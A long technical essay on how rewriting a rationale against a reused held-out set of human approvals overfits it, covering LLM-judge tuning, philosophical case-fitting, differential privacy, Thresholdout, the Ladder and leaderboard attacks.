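Passing the ceiling test is only weak evidence that a rationale has not been overfitted. The 40 narrow exceptions, such as those about wet seats, raised the railway's score from 72% to 82% without improving the rationale, and 82% is well below a ceiling of 90%.

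### Explanations that failed when scored blind

People and language models can usually explain a choice once they know what it was. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* describes a test of whether such explanations help predict choices. Prolific sells researchers access to paid participants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that human judgements are hard to replace.

In the study, people in the UK and US talked to two anonymous AI models and said which they preferred. Prolific tried to predict these choices from the conversations, using measures such as length, flattery and the quality of the answers. Its predictions were right about 66% of the time.

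To improve prediction, Prolific showed a language model some of the choices and asked it to explain them. Prolific turned the explanations into features, such as whether a reply commits to a recommendation or cites named sources, and then scored the conversations on those features blind. Adding the features made prediction 1.4 points worse. Prolific concludes that the explanations were rationalisations after the fact.

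A drop of 1.4 points is small, so the safest reading is that the features added nothing. Blind scoring matters because features like these are vague. A scorer who knows which reply won can find some sense in which that reply committed to a recommendation and the other did not. An executor who could see the approvals could do the same.

Prolific says it would need a retest study, which it hasn't run, to tell how much of the unpredictable 34% is noise and how much comes from undiscovered reasons. We can calculate that if no better predictor were possible, people asked again about the same two conversations would repeat their choice between 55% and 66% of the time. The lower figure applies if every choice is equally noisy (0.66² + 0.34²), and the higher one if some choices are certain and the rest are coin tosses. A repeat rate well above 66% would show that the predictors are missing something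 about the conversations or the people.

### Judges tuned on a few dozen labels

Developers increasingly use language models to grade the output of other models. They adjust the grading model's instructions or rubric, which serve as the rationale, until its grades match human grades. Whether the reported match can be trusted depends on which human grades they used to choose the instructions and which they used to calculate the match.

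Granqvist and colleagues compared four language models as judges on 30 human-graded questions and chose Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. (Claude Opus 4.7 was compared on only 28, because two questions triggered its content filter.) They then added worked examples from 20 of these questions to the judge's prompt and tested it on the other 10, where agreement with the majority of the experts rose from 0.80 to 0.86.

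Keeping those 10 questions out of the prompt was good practice, but at four grades each they give only 40 grades. An answer one step away from the human grade earns half a point, so the improvement is a net gain of five steps. Even if exactly five grades had changed, all for the better, that would happen one time in 32 by chance if each change were equally likely to be better or worse. The 10 questions were also used to help choose the model, although with only four candidates this probably matters less than the small sample.

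The tuned judge then graded 70 more questions. The paper describes these as held out, but the experts had not graded them, so they provide no further check on the judge.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tuned rubrics for academic writing to favour the work of human experts. Language models asked to compare a section of a published paper with a model-written version had preferred the model's version between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time. The researchers used 52 sections from 13 papers, eight for training and five for validation. In each of seven rounds, a language model saw the results on the training papers, including the failed examples, and revised the instructions for generating rubrics. The researchers kept the best version from all the rounds.

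On the validation papers, the experts' average score started 4.2 points below the model's and ended 2.76 points above it. Li and colleagues report that the rubrics generalised without overfitting, citing validation results that roughly followed the training results. If they chose the winner by its validation result, 2.76 is somewhat too high because it is the best of several scores. Choosing by training result would avoid this problem. In either case, luck in choosing among seven rounds seems unlikely to explain a change of 7 points, though five papers are a narrow basis for claims about academic writing.

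A bigger limitation is that nobody recorded an approval in this experiment, and Li and colleagues instead assumed that the published section was better than the model's. A rubric could therefore do well by detecting machine-written prose, and the validation papers would not reveal this because they contain the same signs of machine writing. The researchers knew of this risk and told the model making the revisions to avoid "superficial tells".

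Acharya and colleagues' program uses one set of examples to criticise the current instructions, a second to choose between the candidates and a third only to report the final result. They point out that the winner's score on the second set is biased upwards because it is the highest of many, while its score on the third is free of this bias. They also prove that the leading candidate's score on the second set never falls during the search, because the program stores old scores and never replaces a leader with a lower-scoring candidate. A developer therefore can't take a steady rise in that score as evidence that true agreement is rising.

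### Verdicts on cases in philosophy

Philosophers also revise general principles in response to judgements about cases. Someone proposes a definition of knowledge, a critic describes a case that it gets wrong, and someone else adds a condition to deal with that case. In *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Timothy Williamson argues that this is often overfitting, and that the successive, more complicated definitions fail to converge. He thinks some of the judgements are wrong because people reach them by heuristics, quick rules of thumb that are usually but not always reliable. A theory that fits every judgement will also fit the mistaken ones.

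Williamson (2023), in *Heuristics*, gives the example of Mary, who is in London when a man wolf-whistles at her. She takes a step towards him and slaps him. Nearly everyone would say she was in London when she slapped him, though that isn't stated in the story and people do sometimes walk out of London. Williamson argues that we treat small changes as if they don't matter. This works very well for one step, but if we apply it to every step of a long walk, we have to conclude that Mary never leaves London, however far she goes. The verdicts about single steps can't all be true, and a philosopher who treats them all as data may adopt a more complicated logic to accommodate them. Williamson would keep the simple logic and reject some of the verdicts.

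Critics reply that consistent judgements are evidence. One commenter on the Leiter Reports philosophy blog post *Williamson "the bullet-biter"* argues that a theory should explain robust patterns in how people use language, while real mistakes tend to be local departures from competent use. Williamson accepts that counterexamples "keep theorists honest". Mizrahi takes a position in between, arguing that a counterexample shows only that either the theory or some auxiliary assumption is false. One such assumption is that intuitive judgements are a good guide to the truth.

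Many philosophers therefore revise whichever they are less sure of, the principle or the verdict. They call the result reflective equilibrium, a term associated with John Rawls.

The commenter is right about shared mistakes when a rationale is tested on approvals. If nearly every reader makes the same mistake, it will appear in new approvals too, so a rationale that predicts it has higher true agreement. This is separate from whether readers *ought* to approve of a reply, which can't be determined from any held-out set. Overfitting can also happen without any mistakes in the data. The majority vote of surname rules would have scored 65% even if every reader had marked every letter as they meant to.

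Williamson's description of the cycle applies, because a reviser who adds a condition after every failure will produce a rationale that fits old cases better than new ones. The critics are also right that a failure is evidence. The replies about missed funerals are a good reason to change the railway's rationale, but they can't be used as an independent test of the new clause, because the reviser wrote it in response to them.

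A single counterexample is also weaker evidence against a rationale than against a philosophical definition. One counterexample refutes a definition that claims to cover every case, but a rationale with 72% agreement is expected to be wrong on 28% of replies.

Adjusting the verdicts is riskier, because a reviser who could dismiss any awkward approval as a mistake could reach 100% without changing the rationale. Asking the readers to reconsider is more defensible, but it inflates the score if the reviser asks only about the failures. Suppose again that 10% of the marks are random slips, and that readers give their settled view when asked to reconsider. Of the railway's 112 failures, about 31 are replies where the rationale was right and the reader slipped. Correcting those raises the score from 72% to almost 80%. But about 9 of the 288 successes are also slips, where the rationale was wrong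 and the reader's mistake happened to match it. If the reviser asks about all 400 replies, those 9 become failures and the score is 77.5%, which is the rationale's agreement with the readers' settled views on this sample.

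## Adding noise to the answers: the reusable holdout and differential privacy

A reviser who sees only scores can fit the held-out set only through those scores, so adding random noise to them should limit the overfitting. If the noise is large compared with the effect of any one approval, the reviser can still find out whether a rationale does well overall, but not which replies it gets right. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork and colleagues proved that this works whatever the reviser does with the scores, including writing worthless surname rules as well as honest rewording. But a useful guarantee that allows for 20 noisy corrections needs about 20,000 approvals, and the railway has 400.

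### The definition

Researchers developed *differential privacy* to protect people whose records are in a database. It limits how much any single record can change the probability of any output of a procedure. Let M be a procedure that takes a set of approvals and produces an output partly at random. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two sets S and S′ that differ in one approval, and for every collection O of possible outputs,

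Pr[M(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ O] + δ.

A smaller ε (epsilon) means a stricter limit. At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.11, so changing one reader's mark on one reply can make any output at most about 11% more likely. At ε = 5, the factor is about 148. δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions, such as one in a million, and is zero in most of what follows.

An exact score can't meet this definition. If changing one mark reduces the number of correct predictions from 288 to 287, the score that was certain before becomes impossible. The usual remedy is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls by a constant factor with each equal step away from it. The *scale* of the distribution is the average size of the noise. One mark moves the railway's score by 1/400, or 0.25 points. With noise of scale 2 points, this changes the probability of any reported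 score by a factor of at most e^(0.25/2), so ε is 0.125 for one answer. In general ε = 1/(σn), where σ is the scale written as a fraction (here 0.02) and n is the number of marks (here 400).

### Why it limits overfitting

One of the 400 held-out judgements is the disapproving mark on the reply about a wet seat, and the reviser ends up with a final rationale after all the queries.

1. Suppose someone had swapped this approval for a new one before the first query. The reviser would then have learned nothing about the wet-seat reply, which would be as good as a new case. The chance that the final rationale gets it wrong would be the average true error rate.
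2. Now put the approval back. The two held-out sets differ in one approval, so the chance of getting the wet-seat reply wrong can fall by a factor of e^ε at most.
3. The same holds for each of the other 399 approvals. On average, therefore, the error rate on the held-out set is at least e^(−ε) times the true error rate.

If the true agreement is 72%, the true error rate is 28%. At ε = 0.1, the held-out error rate is at least 25.3% on average, so held-out agreement is at most 74.7% on average. That is under 3 points above the true agreement, however the reviser arrived at the rationale. The reviser would have to learn one reader's mark to write a useful exception for wet seats on early trains, and the noise hides that mark.

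This simple argument covers only the average over many held-out sets, and Dwork and colleagues describe that version as folklore among experts. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, also give a bound for a single held-out set. If the whole series of answers is differentially private with ε = t and δ = 0, the chance that held-out agreement exceeds true agreement by t or more is at most

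3 · exp(−nt²).

This bound is close to the one Hoeffding's inequality gives for a rationale fixed in advance, with somewhat worse constants. A reviser who sees only differentially private answers is therefore protected from overfitting almost as well as one who wrote every rationale before seeing any scores.

### What happens over many queries

Two properties make the definition suitable for a revision loop. The first is *closure under post-processing*, which means that anything calculated from a private answer, without going back to the data, has the same privacy guarantee as the answer. The guarantee therefore covers the revised rationale however the writer arrives at its wording, whether by thinking about the score, discussing it with colleagues or giving it to a language model.

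The other is *adaptive composition*. If several answers are each differentially private, so is the whole series, even when each query depends on earlier answers, and the values of ε add up. Fourteen queries with noise of scale 2 points give the railway a total ε of 14 × 0.125 = 1.75, which would allow the average error rate on the held-out set to fall from 28% to about 5%. For many small values, the total grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of queries. A hundred answers at ε = 0.01 come to 0.54 instead of 1 if δ is one in a million.

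Dwork and colleagues point out that older definitions of stability lack these properties. Under those definitions, a sequence of methods could be unstable even if each method was stable, meaning that small changes to its input hardly affected its output.

A reviser could average away nine-tenths of the noise by asking for the same rationale's score a hundred times, but under composition this counts as a hundred queries.

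The hundred surname rules show how much noise is needed to limit overfitting. With exact scores, their majority vote reached 65% on the held-out set. If each rule's score carried normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the reviser would more often choose the wrong rules to invert, and the vote would reach about 61%. With noise of 10 points, it would reach only 54%. But few revisions improve a rationale's score by 10 points, so this much noise would also hide nearly all real progress.

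A larger held-out set needs less noise, because each approval has less effect on the answers. Dwork and colleagues show that if every answer carries independent noise, the number of approvals needed grows with the square root of the number of queries. So the number of permitted queries grows roughly as the square of the number of approvals, n, which is how Google Research describes the limit. For n = 400 the square is 160,000, but the railway can't count on nearly that many queries, because the rule gives only the rate of growth and leaves out large constants.

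### Thresholdout line by line

When noise is added to every answer, each answer uses up some of the guarantee, even if the reviser has done nothing wrong. *Thresholdout*, the algorithm behind Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, uses up the guarantee mainly on rationales that do noticeably better or worse on one set of approvals than on another.

It therefore needs a training set, which the reviser may read and reread. In the railway's case, this is the few hundred approvals that the writer used for the original rationale. A program holds the held-out set and has three settings: a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B. It works like this:

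1. Add Laplace noise of scale 2σ to T, and keep the result secret.
2. Accept a rationale from the reviser. If the budget is below 1, refuse to answer.
3. Apply the rationale, with the same executor, to both sets. This gives a training agreement and a held-out agreement.
4. Draw new Laplace noise of scale 4σ and add it to the secret threshold. Compare the result with the gap between the two agreements, in either direction.
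5. If the gap is no larger, report the training agreement, without noise. The budget stays the same.
6. If the gap is larger, report the held-out agreement with Laplace noise of scale σ. Take 1 off the budget and draw new noise for the secret threshold.

(One sentence in the paper's introduction has the noise added to the training agreement, but the algorithm and its proof both use the held-out agreement.)

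Suppose T is 4 points and the noise is small. The reviser reads the failures in the training set and writes 40 narrow exceptions for them. Training agreement rises from 72% to 82%, while held-out agreement falls to 68%. The 14-point gap exceeds T, so the program reports roughly 68% and the budget drops from 20 to 19. If the reviser instead adds the single clause about missed funerals, training agreement might be 82% and held-out agreement 81%. The program then reports 82% and the budget stays at 20. The reviser learns that the improvement holds on the held-out set to within about 4 points, but not that the held-out score was 81%.

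The program never lists the held-out replies that the rationale got wrong, because differential privacy, as Dwork and colleagues note, rules out revealing even a few bits about any one record. Anyone who wants to read individual failures has to use the training set.

In total, Thresholdout is differentially private with

ε = 2B / (σn) and δ = 0.

Half of this is for the secret comparisons and half is for the noisy scores. The number of queries doesn't appear in the formula, so a thousand rationales could pass the comparison without changing the total. Dwork and colleagues also mention a one-sided version that counts a rationale only when its training agreement is higher than its holdout agreement. This would suit most revisers, who have no reason to worry about a rationale that does better than expected.

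### A simulated analyst

To demonstrate the method, Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst who looks for useful attributes and then combines them. Each record had 10,000 attributes, all random numbers, and a label of +1 or −1 chosen by a coin toss. They used 10,000 records for training and held out another 10,000.

The analyst measured each attribute's correlation with the label in both sets. An attribute qualified if its two correlations had the same sign and were each at least one standard deviation from zero. The analyst then took the k qualifying attributes with the strongest training correlations and had them vote on the label, much as in the surname vote. Because all the data were random, every classifier had a true accuracy of 50%.

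With k = 500 and an ordinary held-out set, the measured accuracy was over 63% on both sets. This is about what one would expect, since roughly 500 of the 10,000 attributes should qualify by luck, and the earlier formula for a majority vote gives 63% if 1.5 replaces 0.8. The number is larger because the analyst has discarded the attributes with weak correlations. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation and the bootstrap, which reuse data by splitting or resampling it, would not have solved the problem.

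When the analyst could query the held-out set only through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 4 points, the analyst essentially did not overfit to it. The reported accuracy was off by up to 4 points, because Thresholdout returns the training score whenever the training and held-out scores are that close. In another experiment, where 20 of the attributes had a weak but real connection with the label, the analyst still found a good classifier despite the noise. Each result is an average over 100 runs.

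The experiment shows that the algorithm can work outside the conditions of its proof, since Dwork and colleagues used a lower threshold and less noise than the proof requires, and bell-curve noise instead of Laplace. But it tests only one kind of analyst, who doesn't try to get around the program. The held-out set was also 25 times as large as the railway's.

### The budget for 400 approvals

Suppose the railway allows a budget of B = 20 and noise of scale 2 points, so σ = 0.02. With 400 approvals,

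ε = 2 × 20 / (0.02 × 400) = 5.

That is too weak to help. To reduce ε to 0.1 with the same budget and noise, the railway would need 40 / (0.02 × 0.1) = 20,000 approvals. The last column of this table applies the argument about the wet-seat reply to a rationale with a true agreement of 72%.

| Held-out approvals (B = 20, σ = 0.02) | ε | Largest effect of one approval on any probability | Highest average held-out agreement the guarantee allows |
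|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5 | × 148 | 99.8% |
| 2,000 | 1 | × 2.7 | 89.7% |
| 4,000 | 0.5 | × 1.6 | 83.0% |
| 20,000 | 0.1 | × 1.1 | 74.7% |

These are upper limits, and an ordinary reviser would stay well below most of them. Still, the railway learns nothing from a guarantee that allows 99.8%. Working through a differentially private mechanism prevents overfitting only when ε is small, although *Private Online Release of Adaptive Linear Queries* (2026) repeats a common summary of this research, that an analyst who does so "cannot overfit to the dataset".

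A smaller budget lowers ε in proportion. With B = 1, ε falls to 0.25 at n = 400, and the limit is about 78%. But the first overfitted wording would use up the budget, and the program would then answer no more questions. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) make a similar criticism in *The Generic Holdout*. The reusable holdout returns a noisy score each time a hypothesis is overfitted, so someone who proposes many bad hypotheses soon exhausts it. They propose that the program report only whether a hypothesis passed.

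Increasing the noise would also reduce ε, but σ = 0.02 already adds too much. Step 1 adds noise with a scale of 4 points, and step 4 adds more with a scale of 8 points. With a threshold of 4 points, a wording that scored the same on both sets would have a 34% chance of using up part of the budget on the first test. The small samples add to the problem. If the training set also has 400 approvals, a sensible rationale that nobody fitted to either set will show a gap of more than 4 points about one time in five, and most of its rewordings will show the same gap.

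The 20,000 approvals keep held-out agreement close to true agreement, but they don't make the program's answers accurate. A theorem by Dwork and colleagues covers both. Suppose the railway wants 95% confidence that all its answers are within 10 points of the true agreement, for 100 queries and a budget of 20. The theorem then sets σ at about 0.0001 and requires nearly 28 million approvals. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use, and their own experiment did well with far less data. But anyone who uses smaller numbers is relying on experience with particular analysts, not on the proof.

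They also prove a version of the guarantee in which ε grows with the square root of the budget B. With δ at one in a million, this version gives a smaller ε only when B is above about 116, so it would not help here.

### When one reader gives many approvals

All these calculations protect a single approval. If one reader supplied 40 of the marks, a rationale could depend on that reader's tastes without depending heavily on any one mark. For example, if this reader dislikes letters that open with "Thank you for getting in touch", adding an exception for such letters would raise held-out agreement without improving agreement with the next panel.

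Differential privacy must then protect each reader. When two sets differ in 40 approvals, the limit e^ε applies 40 times and becomes e^(40ε). An ε of 0.1 per approval is therefore an ε of 4 per reader, which allows a factor of e^4, or about 55. To reach 0.1 per reader, the railway would need an ε of 0.0025 per approval. With the same budget and noise, that takes 800,000 approvals, or 20,000 readers with 40 approvals each.

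A simpler approach is to treat each reader's marks as one record and average agreement within readers before averaging across them. Then n is the number of readers. If ten people supplied the railway's 400 approvals, n is 10 and ε is 200.

Most collections of human judgements include several from each person, because it is cheaper to ask one person several questions than to recruit several people. In CoVal, for example, each participant saw up to 20 prompts, so counting approvals instead of people would make the protection look up to 20 times stronger than it is.

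### Limits that no method can avoid

A better method could outperform Thresholdout, but the possible improvement is limited. Steinke and Ullman (2015), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, prove that no efficient program with n records can accurately answer about n² adaptive queries for every possible analyst. If the analyst fixes all the queries in advance, the number that plain averages can answer accurately grows almost exponentially with n.

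Their proof constructs an analyst who can identify the records in the sample. It uses a technique from watermarking, in which a company gives each subscriber a slightly different copy of a film to trace leaks. The analyst encrypts the queries so that the answering program can evaluate them only on the records it holds. The answers therefore depend on those records, and after about n² queries the analyst has identified nearly all of them. The analyst then asks a query for which the sample is unrepresentative, and the program answers incorrectly.

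The result rests on several assumptions:

- The answering program runs in a reasonable time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some power of n and of the number of attributes.
- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them.
- The records have so many attributes that the number of possible records grows faster than any power of n.

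If the number of attributes is as large as n², Steinke and Ullman need neither of the first two assumptions, and even a program with unlimited computing power fails. The problem disappears when there are few attributes and many records, because the sample then resembles the whole population in every respect.

Letters differ in so many ways that they meet the theorem's condition on attributes. The theorem's analyst is less plausible as a model of a reviser, because the analyst already knows the true distribution of the data. A reviser who knew how all readers respond to all letters would not need a held-out set. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every conceivable reviser for much more than n² queries, but we can conclude little from it about people who are trying to find a good rationale. Dwork and colleagues have a method that can answer exponentially many adaptive queries,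 but its running time grows with the number of all possible records, which makes it infeasible for letters.

### How wide the margins are in practice

A railway with 400 approvals will have problems long before it reaches 160,000 queries. In *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020) calculated the margins of error that these methods can guarantee and compared them with a simple alternative, splitting the approvals into batches and using a new batch for each test. They found that the published guarantees were often worse than those from splitting, even after tightening the published ones.

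The table below uses their improved formula for bell-curve noise on every answer, with the best amount of noise for each case. The margins for batches come from Hoeffding's inequality. All the margins in the table hold for every answer at once with 95% confidence.

| Held-out approvals | Adaptive tests | Margin with noisy answers | Margin with a new batch for each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10 | ± 54 points | ± 27 points |
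| 20,000 | 20 | ± 9 points | ± 6 points |
| 20,000 | 400 | ± 18 points | ± 31 points |

Neither method is much use to the railway. Noisy answers do better only when there are both many approvals and many tests, and by then the margin of error is wide anyway.

Better mathematics would not change this by much for bell-curve noise. Rogers and colleagues built an attack similar to the surname vote and ran it on 5,000 records. The error it caused was within a factor of 2.5 of the proven maximum, even with 50,000 queries. For Thresholdout, they found a large gap between the proven maximum and the worst error they could cause. With a threshold of 4 points and 95% confidence, their formula for Thresholdout can't give a margin below 18 points, however large the held-out set is. But in their simulations with more than 5,000 records, Thresholdout always answered 40,000 queries, the most they tried,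 with errors of at most 10 points.

Their own method, *Guess and Check*, tries to turn such good behaviour into a guarantee:

1. Split the records into a part for guessing and a part for checking.
2. For each query, use any method at all on the first part to guess both an answer and a margin of error.
3. Compare the guess with the score on the second part. If the two are close enough for the margin to be valid, release the guess.
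4. If not, release a rounded version of the second part's score, and apply a stricter standard to later guesses.

As long as most guesses pass, the reviser learns little about the second part. In the simulations, the method beat splitting the data when there were about 2,000 records or more, and it could answer roughly a hundred times as many queries as the tightest guarantee for Gaussian noise allowed.

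Only about 200 of the 40,000 queries depended on earlier answers, because the simulated analyst asked an adaptive question only when the query's number was a perfect square. The rest were random and fixed in advance. A reviser who changes the rationale after every score makes every query after the first adaptive, and would probably fail the check more often. Even so, 2,000 approvals are far easier to get than 20,000, and the margins are valid whatever the reviser does. If the guesses are bad, the margins grow, so the reviser finds out.

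### Random subsamples instead of noise

*Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Blanc, 2023) shows a simpler way to produce the noise. It is enough for each query to use a random subsample of the data and return one of a small number of possible outputs, so nobody needs to design a noise distribution.

To test a rationale this way, one would draw a random sample of the held-out approvals and report the share that the rationale predicts correctly. Each query would use a new sample from the full set. Because the reviser doesn't know which approvals were sampled, chance differences between samples serve the same purpose as the added noise.

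Blanc proves that the number of records needed grows with the square root of the number of queries, which is the best possible rate. With a new batch for each query, it would grow in proportion to the number of queries. The best earlier methods need a similar sample, slightly larger in some respects and slightly smaller in others. An analyst can also stop drawing early if a rationale is clearly failing, which leaves more draws for other queries.

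Under the formula, each of m queries would draw about n/√m approvals. For the railway's 400 approvals and 100 queries, this is 40 approvals per query. The majority vote of the hundred surname rules would then reach about 55% on the held-out set, down from 65% with exact scores. But for a rationale with 72% agreement, a score from 40 approvals has a standard error of about 7 points, so the writer could not tell whether a change of phrase had helped. Blanc's theorems leave the constants open, so they can't be used to calculate what margin 400 approvals would guarantee.

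The method also fails if the program shows the reviser the failed replies in each draw. The answer is then no longer one of a few possible outputs, and after enough draws the reviser will have seen most of the held-out set.

*Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) stresses that the best method depends largely on the number of *rounds of adaptivity*, the length of the longest chain in which each query depends on the answer to an earlier one. A writer who tests thirty wordings, then uses the results to draft and test thirty more, has used two rounds, whereas testing and revising one wording at a time would take sixty. With an efficient method from Dwork and colleagues, the required number of approvals grows in proportion to the number of rounds but only with the logarithm of the number of queries. Drafting in batches takes the writer little extra effort, but it isn't a safeguard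 by itself, since the surname vote needs only two rounds.

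## Revealing less: one-bit answers and short rationales

A program that holds the approvals can limit overfitting without adding noise. If it can give only a few different series of answers, the reviser can end up with only a limited number of rationales, and a simple correction accounts for all of them. The same correction applies to a reviser who sees everything but may write only a very short rationale. For the railway's 400 approvals, limiting the answers gives a margin of about 17 points after 50 tests, which is still wide but much narrower than the margin that adding noise can guarantee. Limiting the rationale's length gives no useful guarantee with so few approvals, though it has led to a test for overfitting.

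### Counting the possible transcripts

Suppose the railway's writer tests 14 wordings, and the program reports only whether each wording's held-out agreement is at least 72%. The *transcript*, the full record of these answers, is a string of 14 yeses and noes, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible transcripts.

Now imagine giving the writer each of these strings in turn, whatever the true answers would have been. If the writer always reacts to the same answers in the same way, each string leads to one final rationale. The result is a list of at most 16,384 rationales that someone could have drawn up before collecting the held-out set, and the writer's real final rationale must be on it. The correction for a list fixed in advance therefore applies. If there are M possible transcripts and δ is the accepted chance of error, the margin is

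√( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) ).

With δ = 0.05 and n = 400, the margin for 16,384 transcripts is 12.9 points. If the program reported exact scores, each answer could take 401 values, which would give about 3 × 10³⁶ transcripts and a margin of 33 points.

Dwork and colleagues prove a general version. If every analysis fixed in advance has at most a β chance of misleading the analyst, an analysis chosen after seeing one of M possible outputs has at most an Mβ chance. Unlike differential privacy, this result allows an output to reveal one reader's mark exactly, as long as the program has few possible outputs.

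Even one-bit answers can allow overfitting if there are many of them. The surname vote uses only one bit for each of its hundred rules, which is whether the rule scored 50% or more. The margin for 2¹⁰⁰ transcripts is 30 points, and the vote's score is inflated by 15 points. To keep M small over many tests, the program has to give the same answer nearly every time.

### SparseValidate

Dwork and colleagues designed a second algorithm, *SparseValidate*, on this principle. The reviser may ask any yes-or-no questions about the held-out set, up to m in total, but the program stops after B "yes" answers. The reviser should therefore choose questions whose answer is "yes" only when something has gone wrong. After each revision, the railway's writer might ask, "Is held-out agreement more than 10 points below agreement on the training approvals?"

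The positions of the yeses determine the whole transcript. With 100 questions and at most two yeses, there are 5,051 transcripts instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

The writer could also ask about things other than average agreement, such as whether the rationale does worse than guessing for any single reader, or whether a program that picks the five best principles would pick mostly different ones if it used the held-out set.

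A "yes" tells the writer that the rationale is overfitted, but not what its real score is. Dwork and colleagues suggest keeping a separate dataset to find that out. They also calculate how many failures the held-out set can afford. To keep errors within a tolerance τ, it is enough that

B ≤ τ²n / ln m.

For a tolerance of 10 points and 100 questions, this gives 0.87 at n = 400, so the railway can't count on surviving even one failure. With 5,000 approvals, it could survive ten.

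### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder gives the reviser more information because it reports a score whenever there is a clear improvement. It has a step size η of, say, 2 points, and keeps the best score it has reported so far.

1. Test the new rationale on the held-out set.
2. If its score beats the best by more than η, report the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, and store it as the new best.
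3. Otherwise, report the old best again.

A score can't rise by 2 points more than 50 times, so a transcript consists of at most 50 jumps, each with a position and a height, with any number of failed attempts between them. Blum and Hardt use this to prove that the error grows at most like (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions, compared with √(k/n) when a competition reports every score. The number of submissions has little effect on the first bound because it appears only inside a logarithm.

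This is consistent with Steinke and Ullman's proof that no efficient program can accurately answer many more than n² adaptive queries, because the Ladder solves an easier problem. It estimates the true agreement of the best rationale so far and gives no precise estimates for the others.

The guarantee is weak for small samples. For 50 rationales and the most favourable step size, the count in the proof gives a margin of about 18 points with 5,000 approvals and 44 points with 400.

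Choosing η in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates the margin from the data. A new submission must beat the old one by at least one standard error of the difference between them. If the railway's new wording changes 30 predictions, the standard error is √30, or about 5.5 replies, so the new wording needs a net gain of at least six. A wording only as good as the old one would still pass 18% of the time. Blum and Hardt call this test a heuristic because it ignores the number of tests and assumes that submissions don't depend on the held-out set.

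They then recomputed the rankings of a real Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder's rankings were very close to Kaggle's, and the differences were not statistically significant. This suggests that hiding small gains does competitors little harm. It doesn't show that the Ladder prevented overfitting, since there was little of it in that contest to begin with.

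### One bit and seven improvements

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, removed the score from the Ladder's output. Their version returns only whether a submission improved on the best so far. It stops after a fixed number of queries or a fixed number of improvements, whichever comes first.

Suppose the limits are 50 queries and seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to compare it with. The seventh improvement therefore depends on where the other six fell among the remaining 49 queries. There are

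C(49, 6) = 13,983,816

ways to place them. Bertran and colleagues divide the 5% chance of error equally among the seven improvements, so δ is 0.05/7 for each and all seven margins hold at once.

| Improvement | Possible transcripts | Margin at n = 400 | Margin at n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 8.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Second | 49 | 10.9 points | 3.1 points |
| Fourth | 18,424 | 13.9 points | 3.9 points |
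| Seventh | 13,983,816 | 16.6 points | 4.7 points |

For the railway, a margin of error of 16.6 points after 50 adaptive tests is much better than the 54 points that noisy answers could guarantee after ten, but it's still too wide to be useful. If the seventh improvement scores 72%, its true agreement could be from 55% to 89%. The paper's tighter formula for right-or-wrong outcomes narrows this to between 56% and 85%. A rule that always predicts approval is right 70% of the time, so the railway couldn't claim that its rationale does any better.

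The margins apply only if the railway sets both limits before the first query and the program keeps the scores secret until the reviser has finished. Choosing the limits after seeing the transcript would invalidate the count. A reviser who learns that the seventh wording scored 72% and then revises it again has more information than the count allows for. The margins cover only the wordings that the program accepted.

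Lucky rewordings can also use up the seven improvements. This version accepts any gain, so a wording that changes 30 predictions and is no better than the old one has a 43% chance of passing. About 14 such wordings would use up the limit. The railway could also require the six-reply gain from Blum and Hardt's version, which would reduce the chance to 18% without adding transcripts.

### Ways around the Ladder

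The Ladder's guarantee assumes that each competitor has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) extends the proof to competitors with several accounts and shows that the error bound grows with the cube root of the number of accounts. A competitor who opens a new account for every submission sees every score, so the Ladder gives no protection. In Zheng's simulation with 1,000 labels, someone with 1,000 accounts could use the majority-vote attack to score about 80%.

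Five colleagues or AI agents at a railway might each revise a rationale from their own best score and tell each other what worked. The numbers of possible transcripts then multiply together. With seven improvements each, the one-bit margin for 400 approvals rises from 17 points to about 33. Sharing one best score and one limit would avoid this.

Hiding the scores doesn't help much if the reviser can make unlimited comparisons. The attack that changes one prediction at a time still works, because the program reports whether each change improved the score. Zheng describes a similar attack on a competition that shows only ranks, in which one person makes two accounts take turns overtaking each other. In the railway case, the limit of seven improvements would stop the attack after a gain of six replies, or 1.5 points.

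Zheng also found that the self-adjusting Ladder fails against someone who changes two predictions at a time. Its margin for two changes is √2, or about 1.4 replies, so getting both right is enough to pass. A writer could make such changes by adding narrow exceptions that each apply to two replies. The original Ladder would not register such small gains because its step size is fixed.

In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) tried a method that looks more like ordinary research. They simulated a competition with 120 samples, about 40 of which were used to compute the public score, and 1,000 features, none of which had any real connection with the outcome. The attacker submitted a separate model for each feature and kept the feature whose model had caused the last jump in the reported score. The attacker then tried adding each of the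 other features to it, and again kept the one that caused the last jump.

After ten rounds, the model's public error was about 0.4, but its expected error on new data was about 1, no better than predicting the average every time. Ten rounds take nearly 10,000 submissions, which is far more than most people would make, but a program could easily do it. A reviser who tests new clauses one at a time, and keeps the latest one that improved the score, does the same thing.

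Chaibub Neto and colleagues proposed adding randomness to the reported score by averaging it over a few random resamples of the held-out data. With ten resamples, the noise hid the jumps well enough to frustrate the attack, but with 100 or 1,000 it didn't. They point out that competitions would still have to limit submissions, because an attacker could submit the same model many times and average the results.

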